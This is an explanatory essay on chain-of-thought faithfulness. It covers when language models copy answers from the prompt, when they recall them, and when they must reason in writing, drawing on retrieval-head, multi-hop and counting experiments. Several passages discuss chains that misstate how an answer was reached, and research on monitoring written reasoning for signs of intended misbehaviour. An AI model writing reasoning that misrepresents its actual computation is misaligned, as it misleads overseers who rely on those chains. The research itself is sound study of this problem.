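# When language models look an answer up in the prompt and when they must reason in writing, and what this means for chain-of-thought faithfulness

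## Chains of thought, direct answers and faithfulness: the basic ideas

A chain of thought (CoT) is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model may write that the third side is the square root of 169, or 13 cm, and that the three sides add up to 30 cm. A direct answer would be only "30 cm". Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. Since OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, developers have also trained models to write such steps without being prompted to.

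The steps often raise accuracy. They also look like a record of how the model arrived at its answer, and many researchers treat them as one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought by their claims, and estimated that 21.7% base a central claim on the chain being a true account of the model's internal computation. The chain is sometimes a true account, but a model can write the same steps whether it built up the answer in writing, copied it from the prompt, recalled it from training or worked it out silently.

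### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and represents each token with 2,560 numbers (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026, *MicroLens*). Each layer uses the vectors to compute an output, which it adds to them. A token's running vector is called the residual stream.

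A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the usual formula for attention. For position *i*, the layer computes a score *s*(*i*, *j*) for the relevance of every position *j* up to and including *i*. It divides each exp(*s*(*i*, *j*)) by the sum of all such terms to get weights that sum to one, then adds up the positions' contributions in those proportions. Later positions get no weight, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. A layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, and some heads (induction heads and retrieval heads) specialise in copying from earlier text.

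After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and selects one. This single run through all the layers, which yields one token, is called a forward pass. The model then appends the token to the text and runs again on the longer text.

Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and forward to later positions. It never moves down. A result that first forms in layer 30 cannot feed into layer 5, where further work on it might begin. Korbak, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on using chains for oversight, points out that the only way from an upper layer back to a lower one runs through a visible token: the model writes something down, and the next pass takes it in at the bottom. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the arrangement to a person alone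 with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets to what it was on entering the room, and in each interval the person can read the board and add a single word. Anything the person will need later has to go on the board, though a good deal of the thinking in each interval never gets there. (In practice models cache their earlier internal states to save time, but the cache holds nothing that a fresh run over the same tokens would not reproduce.)

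*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts an upper bound on how many operations a model can do in sequence before it has to write. The paper breaks a forward pass into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and counts the longest run in which each operation has to wait for the one before. Adding eight numbers takes three rounds rather than seven, since pairs can be added at the same time, and in general *n* numbers take about log₂ *n* rounds. For Gemma-3-4B the bound is 6,036 + 10 · log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, or 6,206 at the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the length of the prompt therefore adds only ten operations to the bound, whereas each token the model writes starts a new pass that can run up to about six thousand more in sequence.

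These are arithmetic operations, not steps of reasoning. By the same rules, multiplying a 2,560-number vector by a matrix takes 13 of them. The figure is also an upper limit, and a trained model may make use of far fewer operations.

Kolaitis and Sengupta survey complexity-theory proofs that, without a chain, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of constant depth and moderate size. With a chain whose length grows polynomially with the input, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If the chain grows only logarithmically, the model is still limited to TC⁰. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) adds that a chain of *T* steps is enough to compute anything a circuit with *T*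 gates can. It also reports large gains in practice on tasks such as repeated squaring, especially for models with few layers.

We can draw only limited conclusions from these theorems. It is still not known whether TC⁰ is smaller than polynomial time. The results also concern what some setting of the weights could achieve as inputs grow longer, so we cannot use them to determine whether a particular model can handle a list of five names without writing out its reasoning.

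### A staff list and four questions

Suppose, then, that a prompt contains the following list:

> Ana: room 2. Ben: room 4. Clara: room 7. David: room 4. Elif: room 4.
> Meetings: room 2 at 9:00, room 4 at 11:00, room 7 at 14:00.

Four questions about it make very different demands.

| | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Room question | Which room is Ben in? | Room 4 |
| Meeting question | When does the meeting in Ben's room start? | 11:00 |
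| Count | How many people are in room 4? | 3 |
| Ordering puzzle | All five give a talk, one after another. David speaks later than Ana. Ben speaks directly after Clara. Elif speaks directly before Ana. Clara speaks earlier than Elif. Who speaks third? | Elif |

The answer to the room question is stated directly. The meeting question takes two hops, from Ben to room 4 and from room 4 to 11:00. The answer to the counting question appears nowhere in the list. In the ordering puzzle, no single clue settles who speaks third, so one has to combine the clues to get the order Clara, Ben, Elif, Ana, David.

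A model can answer the room question by *lookup*: attention finds Ben's entry and carries the 4 to the output. Nothing needs working out.

*Recall* also supplies a ready-made fact, but from the model's weights, where training stored it. A model can use recall to answer "What is the capital of Australia?" but not the room question, because Ben is invented and no training text mentions his room. Lookup and recall are easy to confuse, partly because researchers call both "retrieval". The "retrieval" questions in *MicroLens*, for example, are science questions and country capitals, so Zahedi and colleagues' findings about them concern recalled facts and may not apply to facts in the prompt. Editing the prompt distinguishes the two. If we change Ben's entry to room 9, a model that uses lookup will answer 9, whereas a model using recall may well still answer Canberra after we write in the prompt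 that Australia has moved its capital to Perth.

Either one can make written steps unnecessary. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) interfered with the chains of four open-weight models in eight languages and measured how much the models' confidence in their original answers changed. On questions that depend mainly on knowledge, the chain mattered more in languages with little training text. When a model had good knowledge of the subject, it tended to keep the answer it could recall, whatever the chain contained. Questions that depend mainly on reasoning showed no such trend across languages.

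*Latent computation* means working out a value inside the layers without writing it. For the meeting question, earlier layers might work out room 4 and later layers use it to find 11:00. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning, review evidence that models resolve some two-hop questions in this staged way, and that the number of layers limits how many hops fit. They also describe a shortcut in which a model has seen the first and last items of a question together so often in training that it may go straight from one to the other without forming the item in between. In one study they cite, performance dropped by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed such shortcuts. What looks like silent reasoning can therefore be recall, which is a good reason to test models on invented people. It can also be lookup, and *Copied, Mixed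 or Computed?* (2026) addresses how to distinguish a value the model computed from one it only copied from the prompt.

In *written reasoning*, the model writes down a partial result, and later passes build on it. Once it has written "Clara, then Ben", it can treat that part of the ordering puzzle as given.

Which of these a model uses depends on the model as well as the question. A large model may solve the ordering puzzle silently, while a small one may need to write "Ben is in room 4" before it can find the meeting. Written steps are necessary for a given model if it cannot reliably solve the task by answering directly.

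### Two routes from prompt to answer

When a model writes a chain, the prompt can influence the answer in two ways. It can shape the chain, which then shapes the answer, or it can shape the answer directly, with the chain as a side branch. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a two-step process in which the model draws a chain *c* from the prompt *x*, then draws an answer from *x* and *c* together. Attention can therefore still reach Ben's entry in the list when the model produces its final token, whatever the chain has said. If the answer doesn't depend on the written steps, the model has bypassed them. A step is load-bearing if changing it changes the answer.

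Zahedi and colleagues illustrate the two routes with a question about the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House. The model's layers may arrive at Australia and then Canberra while it is still processing the question, so the answer exists before the chain is written. Or the model may be able to reach Canberra only after it has written "Australia". The output would read the same in both cases.

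The chain's position before the answer is no evidence for the indirect route, because the order in which a model produces two pieces of text does not show that one caused the other. Lanham, Chen and colleagues made this point early on in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). An answer that follows logically from the steps is only weak evidence. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) observes that a shortcut from the prompt may happen to agree with them. The two routes can also operate together, with the chain raising the probability of an answer that the prompt already favoured.

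### Faithfulness as two questions

The standard definition of faithfulness predates chains of thought. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They contrast this with plausibility, or how convincing people find the explanation. A reader who finds a chain of thought sensible has judged only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies, and a critic who looks long enough will always find an input on which the simplification fails.

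Barez and colleagues break the notion into four conditions, and these divide fairly naturally between two questions.

Causal relevance and causal dependence concern whether the chain of thought causes the answer. A step is causally irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. The answer does not causally depend on the reasoning if something else is responsible for it. For example, suppose the triangle prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy that line into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning where the number came from.

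Completeness concerns whether the chain reports the computation. The chain should include the causes that mattered, but not every operation in every layer. Barez and colleagues' fourth condition, soundness, requires the steps to follow the standards of correct reasoning, and it fits less well here. They grant that a model can reason badly and that soundness is therefore not strictly required, yet they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. It seems better to leave soundness out of the definition, because a faithful record of bad reasoning will include the mistakes.

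The two questions can have different answers. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers, each of which depends on all the earlier ones. To reach 42, the program must first produce 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. The result depends on those numbers, but nobody could tell just by reading them how the program combined them.

The room question shows, conversely, that a chain can be unnecessary but true. Suppose a model writes "The list says room 4" and then answers "Room 4". If the model gives the same answer directly, the chain is unnecessary, and deleting it may change nothing. But the chain is true if the model did take the answer from the list. Now suppose the model takes the answer from the list but writes, "Ben works with David, and David is in room 4, so Ben must be too." This chain is just as unnecessary, and it is false as an account of where the answer came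 from. A test that only deletes text will give the same result for both chains.

Published definitions of faithfulness differ on this simple case. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a training method, counts a process as faithful only if the prompt influences the answer solely through the chain. By that standard, "The list says room 4" is unfaithful whenever the list also influences the answer directly. The standard makes sense for training, where the aim is to make the chain control the answer, but it is too strict as a test of whether the chain is a correct report. Lanham and colleagues allow that reasoning produced after the conclusion was settled may still be faithful, and Zaman and Srivastava warn against treating an incomplete account as a false one.

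A partial account of a model's reasoning is enough for some purposes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, recommends reading chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. This requires only that the relevant part of the reasoning appear in the text. Korbak expects it to appear because hard tasks force models to write their steps down, and models tend to do so even when they don't have to.

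### The order of work

An investigator does best to begin with the question, checking whether the prompt states the answer, whether the model could already know it, and how many steps must be done in sequence. Next, the investigator can compare direct answers with answers given after a chain, over many questions of the same type, to see whether this model needs the steps. A model may use steps it does not need, so it is also worth cutting the chain short or planting an error in it and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. These tests do not require access to the model's internals. With access, the investigator can look in the internal states for signs of an answer that precedes the steps. Changing those states then tests whether they affect the output, since a value that is readable inside a model may play no part in what it outputs. Interpretation comes last because the same result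 can mean different things. If the answer stays the same when the chain is deleted, that is unremarkable on the room question, but on the ordering puzzle it suggests that the model did the work somewhere other than in the chain.

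## What a model can look up in its prompt, and what it must work out

The room question on the staff list takes a single lookup. The simplest known circuit for copying from earlier text is the induction head. If token A came just before token B earlier in the text, and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat", then "on", and so on through the sentence.

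Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* how two attention heads in different layers produce this behaviour. The head in the earlier layer adds a record of the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector for "sat" records that "cat" came before it. When the model reaches the second "cat", the head in the later layer attends to "sat", whose record matches "cat", and copies "sat" to the output. A one-layer model cannot do this, because the record must be in place before another head can match against it.

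The rule works whatever A and B are. To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues give a model the same sequence of random tokens twice and see which heads help it predict the second copy. Training could not have taught the model the order of random tokens, so it must be taking the answer from the prompt. In large models the same heads may also match tokens that are related but not identical, such as a word and its translation.

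It is less certain how much of a model's use of earlier text depends on induction heads. In small models made only of attention layers, experiments that remove heads indicate that induction heads account for most of this use. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational. Induction heads form during the same short stretch of training in which models suddenly get better at using earlier text.

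The literal rule would not answer the room question, because the token after "Ben" in the list is a colon and the question does not end with his name. The model has to match the name in the question to the same name in the list and copy the number that goes with it.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for the heads that do this kind of copying. They used needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model gets a question it can answer only from one sentence (the needle) hidden in a long, unrelated text. In one needle, the top tip for visitors to San Francisco was to have a sandwich in Dolores Park.

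A head counts as copying a token if, as the model writes that token, the head gives its highest attention to the same token inside the needle. Its retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and needles at different depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1.

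In models from four families, only 3% to 6% of attention heads qualified as retrieval heads, and 45% to 73% never copied a needle token. The chat and long-context versions of a model used nearly the same retrieval heads as its base model, which suggests that the ability to retrieve develops in pretraining.

Wu and colleagues then masked heads, removing their contribution while the model ran. Masking the top 50 (about 5% of the total) lowered every model's needle score to below 50 out of 100, whereas masking 50 random heads did much less damage. As they masked more heads, the model first returned only part of the needle, such as the sandwich without the park, and later gave fluent but wrong answers, such as a recommendation to visit the Golden Gate Bridge.

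The 5% figure depends on how one scores the heads. A copying score gives no credit to a head that helps a model find a passage and then paraphrase it. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much attention runs from the words of a question to the relevant passage, using 70 realistic examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this attention score were also in the top 32 by the copying score. Masking the top 32 by attention score almost abolished needle retrieval, while masking the top 32 by copying score had a much smaller effect.

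The heads in use also change from one token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that Llama-3.1-8B used about 13 of its 1,024 heads for copying at a typical step, but 238 different heads across all steps. Masking the heads active at each step did more harm than masking an equal number of the heads with the highest average scores, including on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts from a text. When Lin and colleagues masked the active heads, other heads started copying, but not well enough to preserve accuracy. So if a model gives the same answer after someone masks a fixed list of heads, it may still have looked the answer up.

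Retrieval heads also matter for ordinary documents. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) studies models that process both images and text. Masking these models' retrieval heads cut scores on two sets of questions about long documents from 48.2% to 5.7% and from 71.2% to 8.9%, far more than masking random heads did.

### Lookups inside written reasoning

Written reasoning can itself depend on lookup. Wu and colleagues masked retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct and tested it on exam questions (MMLU), maths word problems (GSM8K) and multi-hop questions (MuSiQue), with and without a chain of thought. Masking made little difference to direct answers but sharply reduced accuracy when the model wrote out its steps. In those steps, the model overlooked information in the question and made up replacements.

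Wu and colleagues suggest that the direct answers came mainly from knowledge in the weights, while a model writing a chain of thought has to keep referring back to the question and to its own earlier steps. This is a good explanation for exam questions, but it is less convincing for maths problems, whose numbers appear only in the prompt. A small model may get so few of those right without written steps that masking can barely lower its accuracy.

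The staff list illustrates the second half of their explanation. A model answering the meeting question in writing might start with "Ben is in room 4" and then add "The meeting in room 4 is at 11:00". Both sentences are lookups, and the second uses the room number from the first to find the meeting in the list. Writing out the steps turns one two-hop question into two one-hop questions. So a drop in accuracy after masking shows that lookups contributed to the answer, but not whether the model copied the answer whole or built it from copied parts.

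### How many hops fit in one pass

Without writing, the model has to make both lookups within a single forward pass, and the lookup of the meeting cannot begin until the room is known. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study how many layers such chains require. Their task applies the induction rule repeatedly to a string such as this:

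> b a e b c a b e b d e a

In the one-hop task, the model must find the last *a* before the final *a* and read the letter after it, which is *b*. In the two-hop task, it must then find the last *b* before that *b* and read the letter after it, which is *c*. The *k*-hop task has *k* of these steps.

Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers are enough to follow *k* hops, so five layers are enough for eight hops. Suppose the prompt links A to B, B to C, and so on up to I, eight hops from A. The first two layers, as in an induction head, give every letter a pointer to the next one. Each later layer replaces a letter's pointer with the pointer held by the letter it points to, which doubles the number of hops the pointer spans.

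| Stage | A points to | Hops covered |
|---|---|---|
| After the two set-up layers | B | 1 |
| After round 1 | C | 2 |
| After round 2 | E | 4 |
| After round 3 | I | 8 |

This works because all the letters update at the same time. When A reads C's pointer in round 2, that pointer has already moved to E. Most of these updates are unnecessary if the question is only about A, but they require no extra layers.

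Sanford and colleagues also trained small models with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters. A four-layer model learned to handle up to 4 hops, a five-layer model up to 8 and a six-layer model up to 16, as the formula predicts. The trained models' attention patterns resembled the intermediate pointers in the proof.

It is harder to settle whether an even shallower model could do the task. If the *one-versus-two-cycle conjecture* is true, the number of layers must grow in proportion to log *k*. According to the conjecture, computers that each hold a small part of a graph and exchange messages in rounds need a number of rounds proportional to log *N* to tell one ring of *N* points from two rings of *N*/2 points. The conjecture was unproved when Sanford and colleagues relied on it. Their lower bound also covers only models whose width times number of heads grows more slowly than *k*. Gemma-3-4B,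 with 2,560 numbers per token, is far outside that range for any question a person is likely to ask, so the bound describes a trend rather than a limit on a model like this one.

A model can also use a chain of thought in place of extra layers. Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer model needs at least *k* written tokens to follow *k* hops, unless it is extremely wide, and that a number of tokens proportional to *k* is enough. Such a model therefore needs at least eight tokens to follow eight hops, while a deeper model can follow them with three extra layers. Sanford and colleagues left open how deeper models compare when they also write a chain of thought.

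### Facts in the weights

Doubling depends on having the facts in the prompt. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues studied chains of facts that a model has to recall. They trained small GPT-2-style models on invented facts, such as who Jennifer's instructor is, and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The models then had to directly answer questions that combined the facts in new ways.

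They could learn to do it, but each additional hop required much more training data. With 500 entities and 20 relations, about 20,000 training questions were enough for two hops. Three hops took ten times as many questions, and four hops took a hundred times as many. The main cause was the number of possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, four-hop questions needed no more data than two-hop questions. When models trained on easier questions first, four hops took five times as many questions as two hops, instead of a hundred times as many.

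The models also worked through the hops in order. Yao and colleagues replaced the internal state at one layer with the state from another question in which one intermediate person was different. Swapping the first person affected the answer most at layer 1, swapping the second mainly at layers 2 and 3, and swapping later people at deeper layers.

From this they argue that the number of layers must grow linearly with the number of hops, and they prove a lower bound:

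*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *p* the bits of precision, *d* the width and *H* the number of heads. The proof assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on which person the question is about, and it holds for the worst case, since some sets of relations allow shortcuts. For the smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768 and 12 heads, the denominator is about 1.2 million at 16 bits of precision. The theorem therefore gives the direction of growth but places no real restriction on a four-hop question. The experiment with swapped states is better evidence that hops use up layers.

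The contrast with Sanford and colleagues' result is probably due to where the facts are. In a prompt, every fact has its own position. If the text gives Robert's teacher, the tokens about Robert can take in that information before the model has identified Robert as relevant. If the facts are in the weights, no position represents Robert until some layer has produced his name, so the model can't begin the next hop until then. Large models do answer some two-hop questions about training facts directly, and more with written steps, but success on one kind of chain is poor evidence of how a model will do on the other.

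### Two hops among distractors

A general-purpose model may never have learned the methods that a small model learns when it trains on a single task. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama2-7B on pairs of premises with invented names. In one template, the first premise places a species in a genus, the second places that genus in a family, and the model has to name the species' family.

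The model could do this when the prompt contained only one such pair. When Guo and colleagues added a second, irrelevant pair, the probability of the correct answer fell by half, and the model gave the wrong family about the same probability as the right one. The base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also failed on prompts with distracting premises.

So the earlier success may not be evidence of two-hop reasoning. With a single pair of premises, the prompt contains only one family, and a model can name it without following either hop.

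To find out how a model might guess in this way, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on prompts with five chains each. Early in training it learned to tell the last item of a chain from the middle item. The middle item occurs twice, once at the end of a premise and once at the start of another, and the two occurrences came to cancel out in the model's output. That left the five last items, among which the model guessed at random. After about 800 training steps its accuracy shot up to almost 100%. It was now following the chain one hop at a time:

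1. In layer 1, each item takes in the item before it.
2. In layer 2, the item in the question finds its match and fetches the middle item.
3. In layer 3, the middle item finds its own match and fetches the answer.

With this method, *k* hops take *k* + 1 layers, so eight hops would take nine layers instead of the five needed with doubling. Guo and colleagues note that the model used this method even though it generally takes more layers. For two hops, however, both methods take three layers, so doubling would not have saved the model any.

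Llama2-7B also had enough layers for the task but had lacked the right training. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one distractor each, it answered correctly with high probability even when the prompt contained five chains.

Models seem to acquire this skill rather late in ordinary pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test made up of seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of public text, reached only about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Smaller models did no better than chance. This was a controlled comparison of models trained for the study, so it shows how slowly the skill emerges, not how well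 the strongest models perform.

A model can get a two-hop question wrong because it missed one of the facts or because it failed to connect them. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) separates the two possibilities by placing the relevant documents at different positions among 18 documents. Across five models, accuracy dropped to the level of the fact in the least favourable position. Each fact's position in the prompt mattered more than the distance between the facts. Telling the models which positions to attend to raised accuracy by up to 11.49% in the weak positions, so at least part of the problem was failing to notice the evidence. Models that wrote out their reasoning did about as well with the full prompt as with only the relevant documents.

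The staff list contains distractors for the meeting question, because it gives three meeting times. A model that can pick out meeting times but cannot tell which is Ben's should answer correctly in about a third of cases, so one correct answer is weak evidence that it made the connection. A better test is to move Ben to room 7 and then to room 2, and check that the answer changes to 14:00 and then to 9:00.

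### Counting records in a long text

Models that answer directly are very bad at counting, even though it should be easier than following a long chain of links, judging by how many steps must be done in sequence. To find out how many people are in room 4, a model has to check every entry, but no check depends on another. In principle, it could check all the entries at once and add up the results in pairs, which would take five rounds of addition for 20 entries.

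In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered records through passages from Paul Graham's essays and asked language models to count them. A typical record was "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86." They compared direct answers with answers after a chain of thought in 12 model groups from the Qwen, Gemma, Nemotron, GLM and Ministral families. In ten groups, the same model gave both kinds of answer. In the GLM and Ministral groups, a different version of the model gave each kind, so the chain may not account for all of the difference between them. The passages ran from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and contained 1 to 20 records, with 30 passages for each combination of length and record count.

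In the shortest passages, median direct accuracy was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Writing a chain of thought first raised accuracy in every group, by 28 to 63 percentage points when averaged over all lengths and counts. Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 45.3% to 96.5%.

#### Broad and targeted attention

Shan and colleagues then examined attention in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using passages of about 10,000 tokens. When these models answer directly, the heads that attend to the records spread their attention over many of them. To measure this spread, they take the share *p*ⱼ of a head's record-directed attention that goes to record *j*, and compute exp(−Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ). The result is 10 if a head divides its attention evenly among ten records, and 1 if it attends to only one. The heads they selected covered about 80% of the records by this measure.

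When the models write a chain, they list the records one by one, which turns the count into a series of single lookups. At each step, the relevant heads attend mostly to the next record. In one Qwen example, the next record received between 89% and 92% of a head's attention to the records at each of three successive steps.

Shan and colleagues suspect that broad attention accumulates noise as the number of records grows. They found that the internal states for neighbouring totals, such as 8 and 9, become harder to tell apart at higher counts, but mainly because the average states move closer together. They did not show that the noise increases.

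Another test measured how clearly the internal states encode the running count, the number of records the model has passed or listed so far. A simple classifier assigned each state to the count whose average state was nearest. It was right 46% of the time for direct answers and 98% for chains, compared with 10% by chance.

The 98% figure comes from Qwen3-8B on 30 passages with ten records each, which Shan and colleagues selected because the model had written a complete, correct and numbered list. A state at the end of "7. Seoul" may be easy to classify partly because the model has just written a 7. On all the usable chains, with 1 to 10 records and various formats, the classifier scored 58.9% for Qwen and 71.8% for Gemma, compared with 46% and 40% for direct answers. The classifier still did better on chains, but for Qwen the advantage was much smaller than the 98% figure suggests.

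#### Removing heads and blanking text

To test whether these heads affect direct answers, Shan and colleagues removed the 32 broadest heads in Qwen and the 6 broadest in Gemma at the point where the model answers. The reported count changed by an average of 54.5% of the true count in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma. Removing random heads from the same layers changed it by 4.0% in Qwen and 6.0% in Gemma.

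For chains, they removed the 128 most targeted heads in Qwen and 6 in Gemma, starting from a late point in the list. These were the results, as increases in the failure rate in percentage points:

| Failure | Qwen, targeted heads | Qwen, random heads | Gemma, targeted heads | Gemma, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the next record | 60 | 10 | 80 | 6.7 |
| Giving the right final count | 100 | 36.7 | 100 | 56.7 |

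The results for the next record are more informative than those for the final count. The heads stayed off for the rest of the chain, so a wrong final count may reflect general disruption, and even removing random heads made the count considerably less accurate. The test covered only ten lists per model. Qwen spreads the task across more heads than Gemma does. With 64 heads removed, Qwen still listed the next record correctly at least nine times out of ten, whereas Gemma did so only once in ten after the removal of one particular head.

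To test whether models rely on the written chain when they answer, Shan and colleagues kept the finished chain in place and zeroed the model's internal states at either the records in the prompt or the tokens of the chain. Zeroing the records left accuracy at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma, while zeroing the chain reduced it to 1% and 15%. By the time these models gave a total, they were using the list they had written and no longer the passage.

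The model's states at each list item also appear to record how far it has got, even without written numbers. Shan and colleagues took the states from one item in an unnumbered list and inserted them at the item before. If the states track progress, the model should then skip a record. Qwen did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when the researchers reinserted an item's own states. The transplanted states also contained the city's name, so the model may have been continuing from that city's place in the passage, whether or not it also keeps a count.

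Which of the two kinds of attention a model develops may depend on its training. Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers with the same architecture to count characters in scrambled Shakespeare. The one that learned to list the characters first developed targeted heads and reached 95% accuracy. The other developed broad heads and levelled off at 21%. They trained only one model of each kind, so we don't know how much the result would vary between runs.

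#### How errors add up in a list

Listing the records has its own weakness, because every lookup has to succeed. If each step fails independently with probability *g*, the chance of getting all *N* records right is

(1 − *g*)^*N*

A small loss of reliability at each step can make a long chain much less accurate. With a failure rate of *g* = 0.02 per record, a model should count 5 records correctly about 90% of the time, but 20 records only about 67% of the time. If a longer passage doubles the failure rate to 0.04, accuracy on 20 records falls to about 44%.

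A version of this formula with an added fixed chance of failure fitted the median results for chains well. When Shan and colleagues left out one count at a time and predicted its result from the rest, the typical error was 3.6 percentage points. However, *g* is inferred from final answers rather than from individual lookups, and a good fit does not prove that the steps fail independently. The fit also does not carry over reliably to longer texts. The best of several formulas for how *g* grows with length, fitted on passages of up to 20,000 tokens, was off by 44 points for Qwen3-32B on passages of 25,000 to 100,000 tokens.

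### Sorting tasks by what they demand

We can now sort the four questions about the staff list by the work they require.

| Question | What it demands | Which steps must wait for others | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room question | Finding one entry and copying from it | None | Longer text, similar entries |
| Meeting question | Two lookups, the second using the result of the first | The meeting lookup waits for the room | More hops, competing chains, a fact in a weak position |
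| Count | Checking every entry and keeping a total | Few, if the model checks entries at once; nearly all, if it lists them | More matching entries, longer text |
| Ordering puzzle | Combining clues that do not settle the answer singly | Depends on the method | More people, fewer clues that fix neighbours |

The ordering puzzle is the least certain entry, because the number of steps depends on the method as well as the puzzle. A person would probably join Clara to Ben and Elif to Ana, put the first pair before the second, and add David at the end. But five people can speak in only 120 orders, and a model could in principle check all of them against the clues at the same time. We would need evidence from a model's internal states to know which method it uses.

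The table helps decide what to test. We should expect a model to answer the room question correctly without a chain, but a correct count of 20 scattered records without one would need explaining. The table can't be used to predict whether a particular model needs to write out its reasoning, though. Shan and colleagues found that, on the same 1,000-token passages with five records, GLM-4-9B gave the right count directly 20% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 100% of the time.

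Even for a single model, difficulty does not always increase smoothly with passage length. With 20 records, Gemma-4-31B answered correctly on none of 30 passages at 5,000 tokens, 21 at 8,000, and none at 15,000. Shan and colleagues could not identify the cause. Reasoning in writing does not always help, either. When Qwen3-32B had to count a single record in 100,000 tokens, it was right 22 times out of 30 when answering directly but only 14 with a chain of thought, mostly because it kept writing until it reached the output limit.

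## Comparing answers given with and without written steps

The easiest way to find out whether a model needs written steps is to ask it the same questions twice, once telling it to answer immediately and once telling it to reason first. If it scores about the same both ways, it does not need the steps for questions of that kind. If it scores much higher with steps, it probably does need them, although a poor direct-answer prompt can also cause a low score without steps.

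### Running the comparison

The two prompts should differ only in the instruction. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) gave two small open models the same questions under two system instructions. One asked for step-by-step reasoning and a marked final answer. The other asked for only a number, letter or single word, with no steps, and the models replied with about one token.

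Ordinary chat models usually follow an instruction to answer without written steps. Reasoning models often think first anyway, and some developers hide that thinking from the user. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) placed an empty thinking section at the start of Kimi K2.5's reply, so that the model continued as though it had already finished thinking. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns thinking off, but a tester can write the start of its answer, show it 20 examples of immediate answers, and mark any reply that still contains reasoning as wrong. Discarding those replies instead could make the model's score too high, because it may reason more often on hard questions. With OpenAI's models, the tester can check that the interface reports zero reasoning tokens.

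A program then has to find the answer in each reply. Mehrafarin and Konstas took the last number, the last True or False, or the last standalone capital letter as the answer, and counted a reply with no readable answer as wrong. The length limit also matters, because a model can reach it while still writing its steps. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 511 of 9,120 questions with a limit of 400 tokens, and on 123 with a limit of 1,024.

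Guessing inflates scores when there are only a few possible answers. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among *c* options on the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/*c*, so

*k* = (*a* − 1/*c*) / (1 − 1/*c*)

On Web of Lies, a set of true-or-false puzzles about who is telling the truth, Llama scored 51% when answering directly and 92% with written steps. Corrected for guessing, these scores become 2% and 84%. The correction assumes that models guess evenly among the options, but many favour a particular letter, so shuffling the options and asking again is worthwhile.

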